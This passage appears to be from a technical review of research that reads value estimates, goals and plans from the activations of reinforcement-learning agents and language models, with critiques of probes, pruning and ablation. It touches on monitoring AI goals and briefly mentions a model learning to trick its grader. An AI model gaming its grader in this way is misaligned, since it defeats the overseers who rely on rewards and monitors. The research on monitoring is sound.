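Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its future reward, because each correct decision earns a reward. An ideal critic could therefore ignore whether a part is defective, and no actor could choose correctly from that critic's activations alone. So even a perfect value representation can lack the information that determines what the agent does.

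The table also shows that the actor's information about value rose by 37%, although nothing trained it to predict value once the networks were separate. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic, through the advantages, had pushed the agent towards situations whose images revealed more about value. The actor extracted almost the same share of the available value information as before. A probe might therefore read value from such an actor more accurately, but the improvement would come from the situations the agent visits.

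### A cheese signal inside the policy

Instead of reading the critic, one can look for a goal-related signal in the actor. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents, drawn as mice, to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Alex Turner and colleagues examined one of these networks in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. When a fork forced it to choose between them, it got the cheese 69.1% of the time.

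The team put the mouse at the start of a maze, recorded the activations about halfway through the network with the cheese present and again with it removed, and subtracted the second set from the first. The result was a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers, which they subtracted from the activations at every step the mouse took in that maze. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time and went towards the top right. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't simply the result of disturbing the network.

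The vector seems mostly to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location, so subtracting it hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Two results count against the vector being a general desire for cheese. Adding it did very little, and a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in roughly the same place, whereas a general desire should carry over between mazes. The location explanation is incomplete, because the modified mouse sometimes behaved differently from an unmodified mouse in a maze with no cheese.

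Turner and colleagues then found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. (A channel here is a grid of units covering the image, with one unit for each small area.) When they set a single unit in one of these channels to a large positive number, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. The intervention worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. The channels therefore pass the intervention test as a read-out of the cheese's position as the network represents it, but they don't measure how strongly the cheese will attract the mouse, which depends on other features of the maze.

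Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, analysed a further 5,239 mazes with a fork to try to work out which features predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. If the mouse gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, and discounted both by how long they took to reach, only the number of steps should matter. The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly had an effect of its own. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was weaker, and dropping it made no difference in a second batch of mazes.

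Turner and Grietzer interpret this as competition between several drives, which they call shards, whose influence varies with the situation. The cheese drive is stronger when the maze resembles those where the mouse found cheese during training. On this view, there may be no single goal to read from the activations. They acknowledge that a cleverly chosen utility function might predict the behaviour equally well. One reader of the analysis expected more capable maze-solvers to look increasingly like simple cheese-finders. The network had only 3.5 million parameters, so these results don't establish what larger agents are like.

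### Preferences left over from earlier training

A larger experiment suggests that agents' preferences can be quite orderly even when training didn't require it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

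They gave each object a score and modelled the chance of an agent choosing A over B as depending only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is compatible with the idea of competing drives, because averaging over 100 mazes hides the effects of distance that Grietzer measured. The scores are utilities inferred from the agents' choices, not their activations.

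Many of these preferences came from the first stage of training. Brown and Young reproduce this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 5 each. If the next target is a black cross, it already has a value of 5 from its shape, so training adds 2.5 to "cross" and 2.5 to "black". The agent now values red at 5 and black at 2.5, so it will tend to choose a red diamond over a black diamond, although its most recent training rewarded black.

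The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It has only 57 parameters for 298 agents (the original 108 and others that saw distracting objects in training). A version fitted to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which targets an agent had in training. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used PPO and the same type of network.

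The leftover preference for red complicates reading value. Red objects never appear in the second stage of the example, so a critic could predict that stage's rewards perfectly without showing that the agent would go for a red diamond. It is also hard to guess which features will carry over. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

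### Reading plans and subgoals

Reading goals from one network's activations as it runs is much easier than comparing different networks by their raw weights, and it has worked considerably better. Some researchers doubt that goals leave any readable trace inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports that probes given the weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not tell which of two tasks each network had learned. The paper argues that the same goal can take too many forms for a probe to recognise.

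The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of its rules. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The predictions also improved when the agent had extra time before its first move, as expected if it was still planning.

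The team then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it had planned. At the last of the network's three recurrent layers, this worked in 98.8% of trials that targeted the agent's own route and 80.6% of trials that targeted a box's route. The figures for random directions were 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar Sokoban agent and found that they hardly needed probes. Individual "path channels" held the plan directly, which is close to dedicated coding. For example, one channel might be active on every square from which a box would go right, and another on every square from which it would go down. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the agent's success rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels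 that didn't carry the plan. Changing the path channels also controlled the agent better than changing activations along probe directions did, with success rates of 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's own movements. The probes had given some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

This agent also shows how reward, critic and plan can differ inside one network. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a 20-step route earns 1 less than a 10-step route and should have a lower value. The path channels behave somewhat like action values, since they carry positive signals back from targets and negative signals back from obstacles, and the strongest signal decides the route. Yet their activity doesn't fall as routes get longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network extends each route a few squares at a time, and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and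 colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They think the critic's output probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic reflects how much of the plan remains but not where the boxes are going, which has to be read from the channels.

A goal decoded from a model's activations may also belong to another agent whose actions the model is predicting. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The models received neither the agents' rewards nor a list of their subgoals. Linear probes could still decode an agent's current subgoal from the model's activations, with growing confidence as the model processed more of the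 agent's behaviour.

The researchers could turn this prediction into action, however. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that changed the activations e to e + Ue. By switching these matrices on in the right order, they got the models to complete longer tasks than any in training, with subgoals in new orders. The matrices worked best in the middle layers, whereas the probes kept working up to the final layer, so choosing a layer for steering by its probe's accuracy could lead to a poor choice. The matrices' success also doesn't show that the models were using the probes' directions, because the researchers trained the matrices separately to produce the right behaviour.

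In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. A small nonlinear probe identified the contents of the grid's cells from the model's activations with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The nonlinear probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded grid. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

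Moving the goal in the model's activations was harder. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read them, did not change the model's choices. The team had to replace activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move.

The same model's movements showed a preference for keys that these probes could not have revealed, because they were trained to find the goal square named in the prompt. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

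## Units and features in language models that track expected success

If a language model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, the value at any point in its answer is the probability that it will finish correctly from there. Most language models have no critic to output this probability, so researchers try to read it from the activations.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer are enough to predict expected success. They call these units "value neurons". They also report a second small set, which they call "dopamine neurons", that tracks prediction errors. If they are right, language models have something like the dedicated cells that neuroscientists have looked for in the amygdala.

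### Training a value probe and pruning it

Each layer of a language model reads a long list of numbers, adds its own results and passes the list on. This running total is the residual stream, and a "neuron" in the paper is one unit of it. Xu and colleagues fed the activations from a single layer into a probe, a small two-layer network that outputs one number, V. As the model writes an answer, the probe gives a new V after each token (a word or part of a word). Training shrinks the squares of these errors:

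γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer, and r − V(s_T) at the end.

This is the same TD error as in the corridor example, where the only reward is at the exit. The discount factor is 0.99999, so discounting has almost no effect. If V is 0.6 after one token and 0.9 after the next, the error is about +0.3, and training moves the two estimates closer together. The last estimate is trained toward the final reward of 0 or 1, which links all the earlier estimates to the actual outcome.

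Xu and colleagues avoid the simpler method of fitting every V directly to the final reward, because such a probe could rely on fixed properties of the question. But they mostly test their own probe just before the model writes its first token, when the model has seen only the question. Even a perfect estimate at that point has to come from properties of the question and the model's ability to handle them.

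To find the "value neurons", they added up the absolute sizes of each unit's weights into the probe and removed the units with the smallest totals. They then used AUC to measure how well the reduced probe ranked questions the model would get right above questions it would get wrong. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH500, the AUC stayed roughly flat even with 99% of the units removed. They got similar curves for coding and instruction-following tasks, and for models from several developers. The AUCs were modest before the answer began, between 0.59 and 0.73 across four models and two benchmarks. At the end of the answer, on another set of maths problems, they were mostly above 0.8.

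To study the "dopamine neurons", the researchers split each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model complete the answer several times and used the share of correct completions as the value. The prediction error is roughly the change in value over a paragraph, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 gives an error of about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors, averaged over all the layers of one model, was 0.28. It fell to 0.15 when they included errors down to 0.1, so the probe could barely detect the smaller errors that make up much of an ordinary answer.

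The activation of unit 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Xu and colleagues plot it for a few answers from two datasets, which is too few to tell how reliable it is. Using the whole probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates raised three models' average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random choice and 67.3% with the best rival method.

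### Why a few sufficient units need not be dedicated units

A layer in which every unit carries the signal equally can produce a flat pruning curve, so a flat curve is not enough to conclude that only the remaining units hold the signal.

Suppose 100 units each respond slightly more when the model is going to succeed. For each unit, the difference between its average activation before successes and before failures is half the standard deviation of its noise. Researchers call this separation d′, so here d′ = 0.5. Suppose also that the noise in any two units has a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher adds up n of these units, the difference between the averages grows to 0.5n, while the variance of the noise grows to n + 0.5n(n − 1). The separation of the sum is therefore

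d′ₙ = 0.5 × √(n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1))).

If the noise is normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(d′ₙ/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For all 100 units, d′ is 0.5 × √(100/50.5) = 0.70, which gives an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a single unit.

| Units kept | AUC, noise correlation 0.5 | AUC, independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
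| 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A researcher who pruned 99 of the 100 units would see the AUC fall by only 0.05 and might report a "value neuron", even though any of the other 99 would have done just as well. Adding up units removes only the noise they don't share, and here a handful of units is enough to remove most of that. If the noise had been independent across units, pruning would have done obvious harm.

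The effect is even stronger at the scale of a real model. A layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the base of several models in the paper, has 3,584 units. If they all carried the signal in this way, the full set would give an AUC of 0.691 and any 36 units (1%) would give 0.689. Shared noise is likely in practice because every unit in a layer responds to the same text. For example, a question that looks easy but contains a trap will cause errors in every unit that depends on how easy it looks.

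The pruning curves don't include two comparisons that would distinguish these possibilities. One is to fit new probes to random sets of 36 units. These probes should do almost as well as one fit to the selected units if the code is fully distributed, and fail if it is dedicated. The other is to remove the selected units and train a new probe on the rest.

There is good evidence that this problem affects real searches for special units. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method for finding units that predict when a model will give a false answer. They trained a classifier on 348,160 units in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The classifier kept 4 to 10 units for each of three sets of questions, and these units predicted false answers with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.97.

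But 19 of the 22 units Cavus and colleagues checked had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit that the classifier had rejected. When two units carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one of them, and which one depends on small chance differences in the data. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared only 45 to 69% of all the units that appeared in either. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated units, at most a quarter of the originally selected units were among those with the largest weights.

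Xu and colleagues select units by a different method, so these percentages don't apply to their units. They do report how much the selections overlap across three related models, one of which is the starting point for the other two. At 1% of units, the overlap (shared units divided by all units in either set) was 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 by chance, so two models share roughly 40 to 45% of their "value neurons". The selection is clearly not random, and part of it predates reinforcement learning, but more than half of the set differs between these closely related models.

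### What happens when the units are switched off

Ablation can distinguish the two kinds of code better than pruning. If thousands of units carried value equally, removing 1% of them should hardly affect the model's performance. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of "value neurons" in one layer to zero, then measured how many MATH500 problems the model still solved. They repeated this for four layers and with several other ways of choosing the units.

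| Units set to zero | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method that combines weights and activations | 65.8% |
| "Value neurons" | 20.3% |

The model clearly depends heavily on these units, but it is less clear that it does so because they carry value. Accuracy was 1.2% when the "value neurons" in layer 5 were set to zero, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a value estimate. A model without that estimate should still be able to do some algebra, just as an agent can play CoinRun after its developer has deleted the critic's output.

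Xu and colleagues tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning by also measuring factual recall. Zeroing the units in layer 2 cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0% on MATH500, from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy on factual recall rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another, so the model could evidently still read a question and retrieve a name.

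This is evidence against a complete breakdown, but layer 2 was also the layer where ablation had done the least harm on MATH500. Length matters too, because a factual answer is short, while a maths solution may run to hundreds of tokens, any of which can go wrong. If the ablation gave each token a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake, a 10-token answer would avoid one 95% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 37% of the time. A fairer comparison would use long tasks that need no estimate of success, such as copying or translating a long passage.

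Xu and colleagues themselves caution that probes trained on different sets of answers may select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. This overlap could explain much of the effect. Some units in the residual stream are many times more active than the rest, and each layer rescales all the activations by their overall size before using them. Zeroing a very active unit therefore changes the values that the layer receives from every other unit.

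Extra comparisons in layer 2 partly address this. Removing the "value neurons" cut MATH500 accuracy by 38.2 points, while removing "rogue dimensions", a few units that dominate the activations, cut it by 9.4. Removing other kinds of unusually large activations or weights did almost nothing. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A stricter test would compare each selected unit with an unselected one whose activations are typically about as large. Setting each unit to its average activation instead of zero would be better still, because it would remove the unit's information about the particular question but keep its usual contribution.

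Another experiment linked the two sets of units. Zeroing the top 20% of "value neurons" in earlier layers of a larger model moved the peaks and troughs of unit 1517, while zeroing the same number of random units barely changed them. The same objection applies, since any serious damage to early layers could move the peaks and troughs. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, which seems right, but their conclusion that the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward is too strong.

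### Reading the question and reading its length

The prediction results raise a more basic worry, because question length alone predicted correct answers better than a linear probe did. Xu and colleagues compared their "value neurons" with an earlier method from Cencerrado and colleagues, which trains linear probes to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, question length 0.62, and the linear probe 0.60. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.52, and the probability of its first token gave 0.48.

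A linear probe with access to every unit in a layer did slightly worse than question length, and the "value neurons" did only 0.05 better. The "value neurons" predicted better than question length in six of the eight comparisons and worse in the two that used the smallest model. Differences this small are hard to measure with so few test questions. Xu and colleagues trained on 80% of the questions, which leaves about 100 from MATH500, and an AUC of 0.67 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.055. They also report each AUC at the best of the pruning ratios they tried, which inflates the scores of the "value neurons" if they chose the ratio on the test questions.

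Question length can help predict value because long problems are often harder, and a model could use length in forming a real estimate of its chances. But a probe that reads only length would give the same output if the model became much better at long problems. Researchers could check for this by comparing questions of equal length, or by measuring how much the activations improve a prediction that already includes length. The transfer results also leave open whether the probe reads more than length. A probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.692 on GSM8K, where question length scored 0.661.

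The probe may also compute part of the estimate itself, since the full version for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 3.7 million weights in its first layer alone. Hewitt and Liang test for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. Cavus and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can reach high accuracy on such tasks.

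This design needs to be adapted for value. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, and every probe passes the control trivially. The random labels have to be assigned by a property that recurs across questions, such as topic. A researcher might label all geometry questions "success" and all probability questions "failure", regardless of how the model performs on them. If the probe learns these labels easily, its score on the real labels may also come from learning which topics the model is bad at.

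The next-token probe in the ablation experiment is a different kind of control task. Xu and colleagues trained it with the same architecture and pruning method, but the units it selected overlapped with the "value neurons" by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. The pruning procedure therefore doesn't always select the same fragile units. But predicting the next token is very different from predicting success. Probes trained on question length or topic would be closer comparisons, and it would be informative to test whether removing the units they select also ruins the model's performance in maths.

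### Sparse autoencoders and prediction errors

If value is spread over many units, a search through single units is the wrong search. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma, looks for directions instead. It turns a list of activations h into a longer or shorter list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the features as closely as it can. Training minimises

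‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt list, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features' activations and β sets how heavily that sum counts. Suppose two units are often both at 3. Separate features for the two units would need a total activation of 6, while one feature pointing diagonally between them needs only 3√2, or about 4.2. The penalty therefore favours features along the directions that the network often uses. A single feature can involve thousands of units, so finding a "value feature" is not evidence for dedicated units.

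*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) applied this method to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model played a small text game. It chose left or right to enter one of two states, which earned no reward, then chose again and received a reward that depended on both choices. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven rounds of each run. Llama 3 70B often learned the best choices without any change to its weights, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

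The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to Llama's choices, which gave them a TD error for each step. They then trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers and looked for features that correlated with the error. The strongest correlation was 0.58, for a feature in layer 34. A correlation that high across thousands of steps is very unlikely to arise by chance, even in a search over so many features. The feature could more plausibly be tracking elapsed time, because TD errors shrink as a player learns a fixed game. Demircan and colleagues therefore also used versions of the game in which the rewards or the states changed halfway through. In the runs they plot, the feature's activation jumped after the change, as a prediction error should.

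Switching the feature off made Llama earn less and behave less like the Q-learning model. Holding it at a negative value also weakened the correlation between later layers' features and both Q-values and TD errors. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in the same layer that was least correlated with the error, which didn't make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak, because a feature with so little correlation may rarely be active. Removing components of the same size, as Barez and colleagues advise, would be a stricter test.

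In a second task, Llama predicted the next move of a Q-learning agent crossing a five-by-five grid, given the agent's earlier moves and rewards. It did better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using them. Four features, all from layer 40 or later, each correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agent's TD error. Switching them off made the predictions clearly worse, while switching off four uncorrelated features had little effect. The correlations are stronger than in the first game, but the TD errors are the Q-learning agent's, not Llama's. A monitor that treated these features as Llama's own expectations would report that Llama was surprised whenever a character in the text was.

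A third task had no rewards. Llama saw a sequence of 401 names from a random walk on a network of 15 points in three clusters, and had to predict the next name. Prediction errors can still arise here, because TD learning works for quantities other than reward. For example, a learner can estimate M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less. Its error is

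δ = 1ₛ + γM(s_next, ·) − M(s, ·),

where 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the present state and 0 for all others. In the corridor from the first section, M(s0, s2) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying by the payment of 10 gives 8.1, the value of s0, so a system that has learned M needs only the payment to calculate value.

Demircan and colleagues found features in Llama that correlated strongly with M and with its errors. The most natural reading is that Llama has a general way of tracking what is likely to come next, including reward. A feature that follows TD errors in a reward task may therefore respond to any surprise, whether good or bad for the model. To show that the feature is about reward, researchers would have to test it on equally surprising events that don't change the expected reward.

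### A read-out that changes with the model

In the experiments so far, researchers fitted a probe to a finished model, but Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use one while the model is still learning. Their method, POISE, replaces the critic in reinforcement learning with a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe estimates a question's value, meaning the average reward the model would get if it answered many times.

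For each question, the model writes two answers. The probe receives the average activations at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning, along with a few measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token. It estimates the question's value from one answer, and the training program subtracts this estimate from the reward of the other answer. The estimate must come from the other answer because a probe that perfectly detected whether an answer was right would output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting that output from the same answer's reward would always give an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing.

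On new maths questions, the estimates of the full probe had a correlation of 0.838 with the model's actual success rate. Choi and colleagues also tested each kind of input by itself:

| Input to the probe | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.569 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.821 |
| Uncertainty about next tokens | 0.780 |
| Length of the answer | 0.494 |
| Full probe | 0.838 |

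Most of the information appears only once the model has worked on the problem, which is consistent with the modest AUCs that Xu and colleagues got from questions alone. The uncertainty figures also show that a simple baseline can be strong, since they are computed from the model's output without access to its activations.

In 18 of 20 comparisons across four models and five datasets, the probe's estimates correlated more strongly with the success rate than those of a separate critic as large as the model itself. However, the critic was given only the question, while the probe also used an attempt at answering it. A linear probe had a higher correlation than any of the more complex probes that Choi and colleagues tried, and it worked about equally well at nearly every layer they tested. That is what one would expect if the information were spread across many units, but the experiment didn't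 test single units.

Models trained with POISE did about as well as models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and took about a quarter less time to train. POISE refits the probe at every step, using recent answers. In one run, the model's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 while the probe's average error stayed between 0.28 and 0.33.

The steady error shows that a probe can keep up with a changing model if someone keeps refitting it. Choi and colleagues didn't report what happens when the probe is frozen, so we don't know how long an old one would stay accurate. It could fail because training changes how the model represents success, so that the old direction no longer picks it up. It could also fail if the representation stays the same but the relationship between the question and success changes. Suppose a model solves 30% of one kind of geometry problem early in training and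 80% later. A probe that had learned to recognise geometry would still output 0.3, while one that read the model's own estimate should rise to 0.8. Testing a probe saved from an early step on later versions of the model would distinguish these cases with little extra compute.

Until someone does this, it is safest to treat a value probe as valid only for the version of the model it was fitted on. Xu and colleagues say that their probes may need refreshing after the model changes substantially. Refitting requires new answers with known rewards, which are easy to get for maths but hard to get for open-ended work, where a monitor would be most useful. The refitted probe also picks up any flaws in the grading, so if a model learns to trick the grader, the probe will correctly predict a high reward for the trick.

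### Units compared with brain cells

The names "value neuron" and "dopamine neuron" overstate how closely a residual-stream unit resembles a neuron in the brain. Neuroscientists can identify a cell by where its fibres run or which genes it expresses, and then test whether cells of that type respond to good or bad outcomes. A unit has no genetic marker, and it has no wiring type because later layers can read every unit in the residual stream and units differ only in their connection weights. Researchers can therefore characterize a unit only by how it responds and what happens when they change it.

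Even the division of a layer into units is partly arbitrary. Suppose one unit holds a value estimate, v, and another holds the position in the sentence, p. An engineer could store (v + p)/√2 in the first and (v − p)/√2 in the second, and adjust the weights of the surrounding layers to match. The model would produce the same text, but it would have two units with mixed selectivity instead of a dedicated value unit. No one could do this to an animal's neurons. In practice the division isn't completely arbitrary, because common training methods adjust each weight separately and tend to produce a few units with huge activations. Units inside a layer's feedforward block, like those Cavus and colleagues studied, are even less arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

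Units can be matched by number only across models that share initial weights. The models in which Xu and colleagues found overlapping "value neurons" all started from the same weights, so unit 1517 in one corresponds to unit 1517 in another, but it would be unrelated to unit 1517 in a model trained from a different random start. Finding the same units in two of these models is therefore more like recording from the same animal twice than finding the same cell type in two animals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their units are not cell types and that the analogy with biological neurons concerns only what the units predict.

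*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded mice in a learning task by stimulating dopamine fibres instead of giving them water. The language model studies include no equivalent intervention. A model with fixed weights can't learn in the same way, but it can learn within a conversation, as Llama did in the two-choice game. The closest equivalent would be to raise Llama's TD feature just after it chose "left" and see whether it chose "left" more often in later rounds. Demircan and colleagues switched the feature off or held it at a negative number, which shows that Llama's play depends on the feature, but not that raising it would work as a reward.

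## Directions in language models that track how well things are going

Several teams have looked for a direction in a language model's activations, rather than a single unit, that separates moments when things are going well from moments when they are going badly. Most compute it by subtracting the average activation for one kind of moment from the average for the other.

### Building a direction from two averages

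The difference between the averages for good cases, such as successes, and bad cases, such as failures, is:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the good and bad cases, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of cases. Projecting a new activation onto v gives its score. Some papers use the cosine similarity instead, which divides the projection by the lengths of both lists of numbers:

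cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if h and v point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It can also compare two directions.

The method has no settings to tune, but the direction includes everything that differs between the two sets. Suppose success raises one unit by 2, but the successful examples also happen to be longer, and length raises a second unit by 4. The direction is then (2, 4). A long failure, with activations (0, 4), scores 16, while a short success, with activations (2, 0), scores 4. The direction would separate the original examples perfectly but mostly measure length, so the result depends heavily on which situations the researchers subtract.

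### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, define value as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goals. To find a direction for it, they used a game in which the player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash" or "mention a precious metal by name". The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph and receives +1 or −1 after each. The player works out the rule somewhere between the second and the sixth paragraph, and from then on succeeds on the first try.

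Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games, playing the guesser. The researchers ran the text through Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and recorded its activations. They used only the first paragraph after the guesser discovered the rule. If the rule was to include a dash, for example, they averaged the activations on the words after the dash and subtracted the average for the words before it. The guesser already knows the rule in this paragraph, so success becomes certain at the dash.

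On 25 new rules, the directions from layers 21 and 22 separated the words before that moment from the words after it with an AUC above 0.95. However, the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, in both the old and new games, so a direction that tracked only position could also do well. The results from outside the game are therefore more informative.

Qwen wrote solutions to 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the researchers asked it whether each answer was correct. The reading on the value axis was higher when Qwen said "yes" than when it said "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the reading was higher for "no", so the axis doesn't simply respond to the word "yes". Readings taken just before the reply separated the problems on which Qwen was mostly confident from the rest with an AUC above 0.75. The reading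 also dropped when Qwen interrupted itself with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". Solutions containing such phrases had lower readings than other solutions at the same distance from the start, so position can't explain the difference.

Steering gave matching results. Pushing the activations towards high value made Qwen predict more often that a half-finished solution would turn out right, and made it backtrack less. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effect. On 225 programming problems, high-value steering produced shorter code with fewer comments, while low-value steering produced long, rambling comments.

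These results fit well with the axis tracking confidence, but it is a poor guide to correctness. The researchers altered working programs in several ways and compared the readings before and after, using Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Shuffling the lines gave the largest gap (1.05), and renaming the variables to single letters gave the second largest (0.69). Code with renamed variables looks odd but still works, yet its reading fell further than that of normal-looking code with genuine bugs or syntax errors.

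The axis also gives sensible readings on some ordinary requests. Among 57,432 user prompts, the highest readings came from precise tasks, such as extracting a figure from a supplied text in a fixed format. The lowest came from politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, and from open-ended requests, such as a paragraph about Swan Lake. The pattern was absent in the version of Qwen that had only been pretrained. Jiang and colleagues infer that later training made the model more confident about well-defined tasks. That is plausible, but prompt length could also explain the pattern, because the examples they give at the bottom of the ranking are a few words long and those at the top contain whole passages.

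Fine-tuning Qwen on one benchmark also raised the readings for correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not for answers to an unrelated set of maths problems.

### Confidence in a course of action or desire for an option

If the value axis measured how desirable something is, it might show which preferences a model has learned. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training each of 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, without using the value axis.

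After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The team then put each option into the model's reply in turn and recorded which one had the highest reading on the axis. The preferred word came top in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after it, and the rate rose for 44 of the 50 words. Using the highest reading to identify the favourite word would still give the wrong answer in almost two thirds of trials, even though the model's choices make the favourite obvious.

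The reading also depended on where the word appeared. In ten of the trained copies, the preferred word came top in 35.9% of trials when it was in the model's own reply, up from 24.1%. When it was in the user's list of options, the rate hardly changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%. Steering gave a similar result. When the researchers raised the value of one option in the list while the original Qwen was reading it, Qwen did not choose that option more often. It chose the option most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering. They conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course rather than the desirability of an option. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who hopes to read goals from activations.

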